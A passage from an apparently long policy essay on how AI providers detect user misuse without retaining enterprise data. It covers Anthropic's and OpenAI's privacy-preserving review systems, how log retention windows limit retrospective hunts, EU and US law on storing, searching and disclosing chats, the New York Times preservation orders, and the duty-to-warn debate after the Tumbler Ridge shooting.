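Anthropic's system has a similar design. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company developed it with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, and a customer that chooses all three gets the following process:

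1. Real-time classifiers check the request, as they do for everyone else.
2. The prompt and output go to the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic and the cloud company keep no copies after the transfer.
3. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. They look for serious misuse, such as work on offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials.
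4. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses.
5. The customer's security team looks up the original transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, adds that Amazon and Google run the checks themselves for customers who use Claude through Bedrock or Google's own service. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come in late November. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, says customers must report back, which lets Anthropic learn whether an alert was right.

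Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify the length of the rolling window. The DeepLearning.AI article predicted that the 30-day requirement would continue, while The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. That arrangement could be better for hunting for misuse than the original rule, because a bank that keeps its logs for a year could search all twelve months itself.

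| | Standard 30-day rule | EFS with all options | PSP with customer storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | With Anthropic or the cloud seller | Customer's cloud account | Customer's infrastructure |
| Who reviews an alert | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer's security team | Customer |
| What the provider's staff receive | Flagged conversations | The customer's report | Category and severity |
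| Can the provider's staff read unflagged content? | Only through a controlled process | No | No |

The last row matters most for a retrospective hunt. In June, Anthropic said its employees could read retained conversations only if they were flagged for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. An analyst with a new hypothesis could presumably have used software to search the rest, but couldn't simply have read the results. In the later wording, automated flags are only an example of how human review can begin, which may leave more room for hunting.

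Anthropic also changed its wording on deletion. In June, it said data could be kept beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation. The later help page instead mentions data flagged by automated systems, while the list of covered models still refers to investigations. An analyst who finds something odd on day 29 needs the broader exception for investigations, because otherwise the evidence may be deleted before anyone has written a rule to flag it.

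### Who can follow a hypothesis that no category covers

Suppose the rental fraudsters use a letter-writing service that runs on Claude or ChatGPT, and the service uses EFS or PSP. A request for a deposit doesn't resemble the cyberattacks, biological work or stolen credentials that Anthropic gives as examples. If no other check covers it, nobody gets an alert. An OpenAI or Anthropic analyst who suspects this kind of fraud has no text to search.

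The letter-writing service has the text and could run the hunt itself. In some ways it is better placed than the provider, because a company knows who its employees are, what they are working on and which agents it has authorised. It can often tell whether a rise in usage comes from a stolen key or a busy week. But it sees only its own traffic. If the fraudsters spread their 40 accounts over 20 such services, each would have two accounts and about 20 suspicious letters a month, and the pattern would be much harder to notice. Many small companies don't have anyone to look for it. Customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

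The customer may also be the one misusing the AI. The covert platform for life scientists used ZDR to hide its users' conversations. If its operator had received a Safety Case, he could have ignored it or reported that it was a false alarm. OpenAI's signal is more useful here because OpenAI receives it too and can act without the customer's cooperation, but the signal still depends on having a category that fits the misuse.

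A provider could instead write the rental-fraud query as a new automated check, run it in every customer's storage and collect only the number of hits. Neither company says that it does this. An analyst couldn't tell from the number alone whether any of the hits were real. In the rental example, the first filter flagged about 10,360 conversations, of which only 360 were fraudulent. Customers would have to read the hits, which would take about 345 hours in total, and report what they found.

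Counting hits by account would preserve some ability to hunt for misuse even without the text. If the software showed that 39 accounts each had several hits while nearly all the others had one or none, the analyst would have good reason to ask those customers to allow a closer look. Such a count reveals much less than a conversation does, but customers would still need to agree to it, and a count drawn from a handful of accounts could reveal something private.

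Anthropic accepts that a human reviewer can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but replies that regulated companies need the reviewer to be one of their own employees, who already has clearance to see the material. OpenAI replies that customers can choose to share content when they appeal or help an investigation. These are reasonable answers to who should check an alert, but they don't help with misuse that produces no alert.

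A better defence is that investigators can search other logs. OpenAI and Anthropic still store consumer chats and ordinary business traffic, so they can discover a tactic there, write a rule for it and run that rule in customers' private storage. This should work for any tactic that turns up in both places, but it fails for misuse recorded only in private storage, such as an attack on a bank's internal systems by the bank's own agents.

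Misusers can't easily move to private storage, because ZDR requires approval, but they can get in with a stolen key or by signing up to a service that has approval. Searches for misuse therefore probably lose little when a bank uses ZDR internally, and more when a company resells access to the public. Anthropic's temporary ZDR option reflects this difference by covering internal applications by default and requiring separate terms for resellers.

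Both systems also make it harder to turn discoveries into better filters. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic won't use EFS data to train models or classifiers. An example of a new tactic would stay in the customer's storage unless the customer chose to share it, and Anthropic would have to invent similar examples for training.

In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the dispute was about how much raw content a provider needs in addition to its signals. He said Anthropic wanted enough to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

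### What a 30-day window hides

A short retention period limits hunting even when investigators can read every stored log. If a campaign has been running for 130 days when investigators find it, a 30-day log contains 30/130, or 23%, of its activity, assuming a steady pace. For a nine-month campaign, such as the one against Vietnamese targets, the share is 11%.

Victims from the first 100 days of the campaign won't appear in the log, so the provider can't warn them. Accounts that the group abandoned early will also be missing, along with any careless mistakes it made while setting up. The provider also can't work out how long the tactic went undetected. If a look-back finds it on the oldest day of a 30-day log, the provider knows only that the tactic is at least 30 days old.

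A retention window affects short operations differently because they usually end before the next hunt begins, so investigators can find them only while their traces remain in the log. If a log keeps records for *W* days, an operation lasting *L* days leaves traces in it for *L* + *W* days from the operation's start. With a hunt every *H* days, an average of (*L* + *W*)/*H* hunts take place during that time. The table applies this formula to a 34-hour operation with a hunt every 14 days. As in the earlier model of delay, *q* is the chance that a single hunt succeeds.

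| Retention window | Chance of finding it, *q* = 0.5 | Chance of finding it, *q* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30% | 15% |
| 30 days | 78% | 47% |
| 90 days | 99% | 85% |

Like the earlier model, these figures assume that every hunt has the same chance of success, which is optimistic. They still show that 30 days is much better than a week, and that a provider can make up for a short window by hunting more often, without storing more conversations. With a 30-day window, weekly hunts raise the chance at *q* = 0.25 from 47% to 72%.

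Patient attackers gain the most from a fixed retention period. In Houze's example, if the question about the software's weakness comes 20 days before the question about remote access, a 30-day log holds both for only ten days. A hunt every 14 days would have a 71% chance of falling in that period, while a daily automated check would always find both questions in the log. If the attacker waits 31 days between questions, no search of the log can connect them because the first has already been deleted.

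A provider could deal with this by keeping a short record of each account after deleting the text, such as a running risk score. But the score would have to come from a rule that already existed. The first question looked like ordinary research when it arrived, so only an ordinary score would remain.

### What survives when flagged content lasts longer

Many providers keep flagged conversations longer than the rest. Anthropic can keep them for up to two years, and Google's standard terms for Vertex AI provide for prompt logs only when a classifier flags something. As a result, providers lose the records of misuse that their rules miss, though the policy seems a sensible compromise because it spares most users longer storage.

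Suppose that every month a provider's users have 1,000 conversations involving a familiar fraud and 400 involving the rental fraud. An existing rule catches 900 of the familiar ones. It isn't designed for the rental fraud, and flags those letters only by accident, at the same rate of one in a thousand as harmless conversations. The provider deletes unflagged conversations after a month and keeps flagged ones for two years. If nothing else changes, this is what remains from the 23 older months:

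| | Actual conversations | Still in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar fraud | 23,000 | 20,700 |
| Rental fraud | 9,200 | About 9 |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | About 230,000 | About 230,000 |

The rental fraud made up 29% of the fraudulent conversations but makes up only 0.04% of those in the archive. An analyst who studied the archive to decide what to look for next would conclude that the rental fraud hardly existed. The old rule missed 10% of the familiar fraud, but the provider has deleted those cases, so a test on the archive would show that the rule catches all of it. A new classifier trained on this data would learn to copy the old rule, including its mistakes.

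The policy also protects honest users less than it appears to. More than nine-tenths of the archived conversations are harmless, but the provider keeps them for two years because they resembled fraud.

Keeping a random sample of unflagged conversations would correct much of the bias. In the rental example, the new rule produces about 200 hits, all false, in a month without the fraud and about 524 hits in a month with it. If the provider kept a random 10% of its older conversations, searching them would produce about 20 hits for each month before the fraud began and about 52 for each month after. That difference is large enough to show when the fraud began, though the sample would miss most of the accounts and victims involved.

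A provider with 10 million conversations a month that kept such a sample for another five months would store 15 million conversations at any time instead of 10 million. Keeping everything for six months would mean storing 60 million. The sample is the better choice, though it would still expose some people whose conversations nobody had reason to suspect. OpenAI does something similar in its Decisions API. For customers on Private Retention with PSP, it may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests, but only software may review them unless the law requires a person to look.

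## What the law requires and forbids

A random sample of ordinary conversations would help investigators, but a provider needs a legal reason to keep it. EU law requires companies to justify both storing conversations and searching them. US federal law mostly lets providers read their own logs but limits whom they can share them with. Neither imposes a general duty to search for misuse.

### One hunt under EU data protection law

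The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever it is based. Suppose the 10 million conversations in the rental-fraud example come from European users. The provider wants to run its filter over all of them, have staff read the 524 that pass both checks, ban the fraudsters, and run the new rule over older logs.

Any use of personal data needs one of six legal bases. Consent would not work because the fraudsters would refuse it, so the provider would probably rely on its "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), a consultation draft from the body that brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set out three conditions: the provider must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and users' rights and interests must not outweigh it. The provider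 must assess all three before the search starts, and record its reasoning.

The Board accepts that a company may have a legitimate interest in stopping customers from misusing its service. But the company must state precisely what it wants to prevent, and a general reference to "combating fraud" is not enough. Writing down a specific hypothesis helps a lot, such as "Fraudsters are using new accounts to write letters that demand a deposit before any viewing." A search for anything odd is much harder to defend, even though it has the best chance of finding a harm nobody had listed.

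The provider must next show that it couldn't reasonably achieve the same result by less intrusive means. The filter easily meets this test, because reading 5,000 random conversations would expose more people's conversations to staff and would probably find nothing. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation still requires the provider to use no more data than it needs. It could restrict the search to accounts opened in the past 90 days and count hits by account before staff read any conversations, so that they might never open most of the 200 harmless ones.

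Weighing the fraud against users' privacy is harder. PPC Land reports that most companies in a set of cases collected by the Board failed at this stage. The balance depends on the sensitivity of the data, users' reasonable expectations, the consequences for them, and any safeguards. The Board wants the fraud to be of "substantial importance", and repeats an older warning about security tools that intrusively analyse the content of communications. The search for rental fraud should pass if the privacy notice describes such searches plainly and staff read few innocent conversations. The same kind of search for people who share a chatbot subscription with a flatmate probably wouldn't, because the harm is so small.

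A more serious obstacle is Article 9 of the GDPR, which generally bans the use of data about people's health, politics, religion or sex lives. A company's legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that if a company collects mixed data together and can't separate it, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Ten million conversations contain a great many sensitive items. Even if the provider is looking only for messages about deposits, its filter has to process the diagnoses in the logs too. The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law, which a company can't create itself.

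The GDPR does not specify how many days logs may be kept, but the provider must be able to justify the period it chooses. The possibility that a future analyst will think of something new to search for is a weak justification for keeping everything. Analysts can therefore search only as far back as some earlier, documented reason for retention allows. A random 10% sample would be easier to defend than a full archive, especially if the provider could show that it used the sample to test rules and then deleted it on schedule.

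Article 22 of the GDPR generally lets people refuse to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if the effects on them are legal or similarly serious. A ban from a chatbot may meet that test for a user whose business depends on the account, even if it would be trivial for others. Human review solves this only if the reviewer can really decide against a ban. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself when lenders relied heavily on it. A reviewer who banned every flagged account would probably not satisfy Article 22.

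Any user, including a fraudster, can also object to the search. The provider may continue if it has compelling grounds that override the objection, and it should have such grounds in a documented fraud case.

A provider normally handles business customers' data as a "processor", acting on the customer's instructions. If it searches the data for its own purposes, it takes on responsibility as a "controller" and needs its own legal basis. This is one good reason for a business customer, such as a bank, to object to a rule that lets the provider retain its data.

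The EU is now revising the GDPR. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, national governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Neither position is likely to take a provider's logs outside the law if the provider can link the codes back to accounts.

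### What the AI Act says about logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for a narrow group of systems, those classed as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the companion rule, which requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

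High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit, and some safety components of regulated products. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because somebody might misuse it. If a software firm builds a CV-screening tool on a rented model, the logging duty falls mainly on that firm. The "events" it must log need not include the full text of every prompt. The logs are meant to trace how the system functions, so they could satisfy Article 12 and still be nearly useless for finding fraud.

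These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those for listed uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The same regulation contains a rule that is about as close as EU law comes to a legal incentive to hunt for misuse. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A recital, which guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself, lists abuse detection among the possible safeguards and calls for providers to correct misuse they observe, including workarounds. If a search uncovered a new workaround, the provider would therefore have to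 fix it.

### Reporting incidents to regulators

The AI Act places separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and Steptoe points out that the 2026 amendments didn't delay them. Makers of models that pose systemic risk must track and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, companies that sign agree to monitor their models after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties, watching public forums, and privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs. Companies can choose among these methods, so searching logs is optional.

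Some US states have passed their own reporting laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
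| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Most of the misuse in the published threat reports would fall below these thresholds. The extortion campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-2002 could plausibly count as a serious breach under the EU code. No published case comes near SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The rental fraud wouldn't trigger any of the rules unless the losses were enormous, so threat reports on ordinary fraud and propaganda remain voluntary.

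These deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident. A company that searches its logs more thoroughly will learn of more incidents and have to report more of them. Regulators who compare companies by their number of reports would therefore reward companies that search less, because those companies would look safer.

### Who may read and disclose the logs in the United States

The Stored Communications Act of 1986, the main federal law on stored messages, makes it a crime to break into stored communications but exempts access that the service's provider authorises. The Act therefore does not prohibit a provider's staff from searching its logs, although the provider's contracts and state privacy laws still apply.

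The Act is much stricter about disclosure. A provider it covers can't normally give the contents of customers' communications to outsiders. Three exceptions matter for misuse:

- In an emergency, it may give the government contents that relate to a danger of death or serious physical injury, if it believes in good faith that they can't wait.
- It may disclose what it needs to in order to protect its own rights or property.
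- It may give the police contents that it came across inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime.

The last of these exceptions is a poor fit for hunting, because an analyst who wrote a query to find fraudulent letters to tenants can hardly say that the letters turned up by accident. Unless another exception applied, the provider might have to wait for a warrant.

Different rules apply to account records, such as names and network addresses. A provider may give them to almost anyone except the government, which can get them only in specified circumstances. So OpenAI can pass a list of suspicious addresses to Anthropic more freely than to the FBI.

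It is uncertain whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. The Act protects electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, but a chatbot user is writing to the company's own computer. If the company counts as the recipient, it can consent to disclosure itself. The Act also protects remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. This seems closer to what a chatbot does, but the data is protected only if the provider holds it solely for storage or processing and has no authority to access it for other services. Terms that let a company read chats for safety, or train models on them, may remove that protection. The permission that makes searching chats for misuse lawful could therefore leave users with less protection against disclosure.

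Child sexual abuse is the only subject that US law clearly requires providers to report. A covered provider that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, and it increased how long providers must preserve reported material from 90 days to a year. Services with at least 100 million monthly users face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report and up to $1 million for later ones.

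But this law doesn't require anyone to search. The duty to report begins only once someone knows of such material, so it applies to an investigator who finds it by searching but not to a company that never looks. There is a constitutional reason not to require searches. If the government did, courts might treat companies as its agents, and defendants could challenge the evidence as the product of an unconstitutional search.

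No general federal law sets a minimum period for storing conversations. Government investigators can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a warrant. This doesn't help if the provider has already deleted the conversation. California's privacy law forbids companies from keeping personal information longer than is reasonably necessary for a purpose they have disclosed, but it lets them refuse a deletion request when they need the data for security.

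### The fight over deleted ChatGPT conversations

A court can also override a company's retention policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and by May 2025 it was demanding 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. That month Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order didn't cover Enterprise customers or API customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

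OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already saved. By then the parties were arguing over what the newspapers could see. On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) says that the sample was drawn at random from conversations dated December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business plans and the API.

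OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang refused and that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein's view that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against relevance. After software had removed or masked identifying details, OpenAI complied and restricted what the plaintiffs could copy.

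A decent argument for the ruling is that if OpenAI had designed the search, the plaintiffs would have received only what that search was built to find. An archive of flagged conversations has the same problem. But the ruling also gave the plaintiffs' lawyers access to millions of strangers' chats that had nothing to do with newspapers.

In March 2026 Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She did not decide a request for sanctions. In August the court dismissed some of the Times' claims, but the central dispute over fair use continued into the autumn. OpenAI says that Anthropic, in a separate lawsuit, was willing to produce five million conversations.

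OpenAI had kept these conversations to run its service, and a newspaper obtained them for a copyright case. Any log that a provider keeps to search for misuse could also be obtained for an unrelated lawsuit, whatever the provider promises in its privacy policy. The preservation order didn't make users safer either. OpenAI said at the time that it stored the preserved chats separately and would use them only to meet legal obligations, so its abuse investigators couldn't search them.

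### When a provider must warn the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after automated systems flagged conversations about gun violence. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, says she kept using ChatGPT through other accounts.

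OpenAI staff had considered telling the police but decided against it (CP24, 2026). The company's threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had found no credible or imminent planning (1News, 2026). Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the authorities. Edelson is a plaintiffs' law firm, so it has an interest in that version. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting. It later changed its procedures and said it would refer the same account to the police today.

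An existing rule caught the first account eight months before the attack, so no retrospective search was needed to find it. A search for the banned user's new accounts might have helped, but even after a perfect search, the provider would have faced the same decision about whether to call the police.

The law seems to have let OpenAI decide whether to disclose a user's information. Canada's federal privacy law permits a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, or when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a crime is about to happen, but doesn't require it to. The US emergency exception also permits disclosure without requiring it. The nearest American duty comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case which held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient threatens. That duty depends on the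 relationship between therapist and patient, and extending it to a chatbot company would be a large step.

The EU goes further. Its Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A chatbot that stores conversations arguably counts as hosting, though legislators mostly had websites and social networks in mind. The GDPR limits how far a company can go beyond this. The European Data Protection Board says companies may report threats they occasionally become aware of, but generally can't collect data systematically to pass it to the police unless a law requires it. A European provider can therefore report a threat it finds while protecting its service, but it would need a much clearer legal basis to search all its logs for users who might kill someone.

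People who want a duty to warn argue that the provider may be the only one who knows about a threat. Parents, teachers and police can't see the chats, and once a company has read them, its silence protects little privacy. Supporters also reasonably object to the word "imminent", because an attack eight months away isn't imminent but leaves time to remove a gun or get someone treatment. A ban alone can make matters worse, since the user opens another account and the company may lose track of them. A legal duty would at least take the choice away from executives who worry about publicity, and give every company the same threshold.

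Civil-liberties advocates answer that people type violent things for many reasons. They write thrillers, vent about an ex-husband, or ask whether a horrible thought means they are dangerous. Some of them will stop asking if they believe the company might report them to the police, and a police visit to someone in a mental health crisis can turn violent. A company that can be penalized for failing to report someone, but not for reporting someone by mistake, will report too much. Staff in another country also have little idea how the local police will treat the person they name. And once companies have built a system to report future violence, a government can ask them to use it to report protest or blasphemy as well.

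Invented but fairly generous numbers help to compare these arguments. Suppose a service has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning a serious attack. A classifier catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000, so it flags 90 planners and about 100,000 innocent people. Reviewers then clear 99% of the innocent people and keep 90% of the planners. The police receive the names of 81 planners and about 1,000 innocent people, or roughly 12 innocent people for each planner. Someone who cares most about preventing shootings may accept that ratio more readily than someone who has been the target of an armed police visit.

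In June 2026, two advocates called the Canadian government's digital safety bill, which covers chatbots, a good first step (The Canadian Press, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*, 2026). British Columbia has considered suing OpenAI. In September, after an article about the shooter's alleged conversations with ChatGPT, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant the existing bill (The Canadian Press, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says*, 2026).

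A narrow duty to report threats would probably be better than leaving the choice to companies or ordering them to scan everything. It could apply once a trained reviewer had concluded that a threat against identifiable people or a particular place was credible, even if the attack wasn't imminent. It needn't require companies to search for such threats, and it could protect those that reported in good faith. Lawmakers should also make companies publish how many people they report and how many of those reports the police found justified, because nobody can set a sensible threshold for reporting without both numbers.
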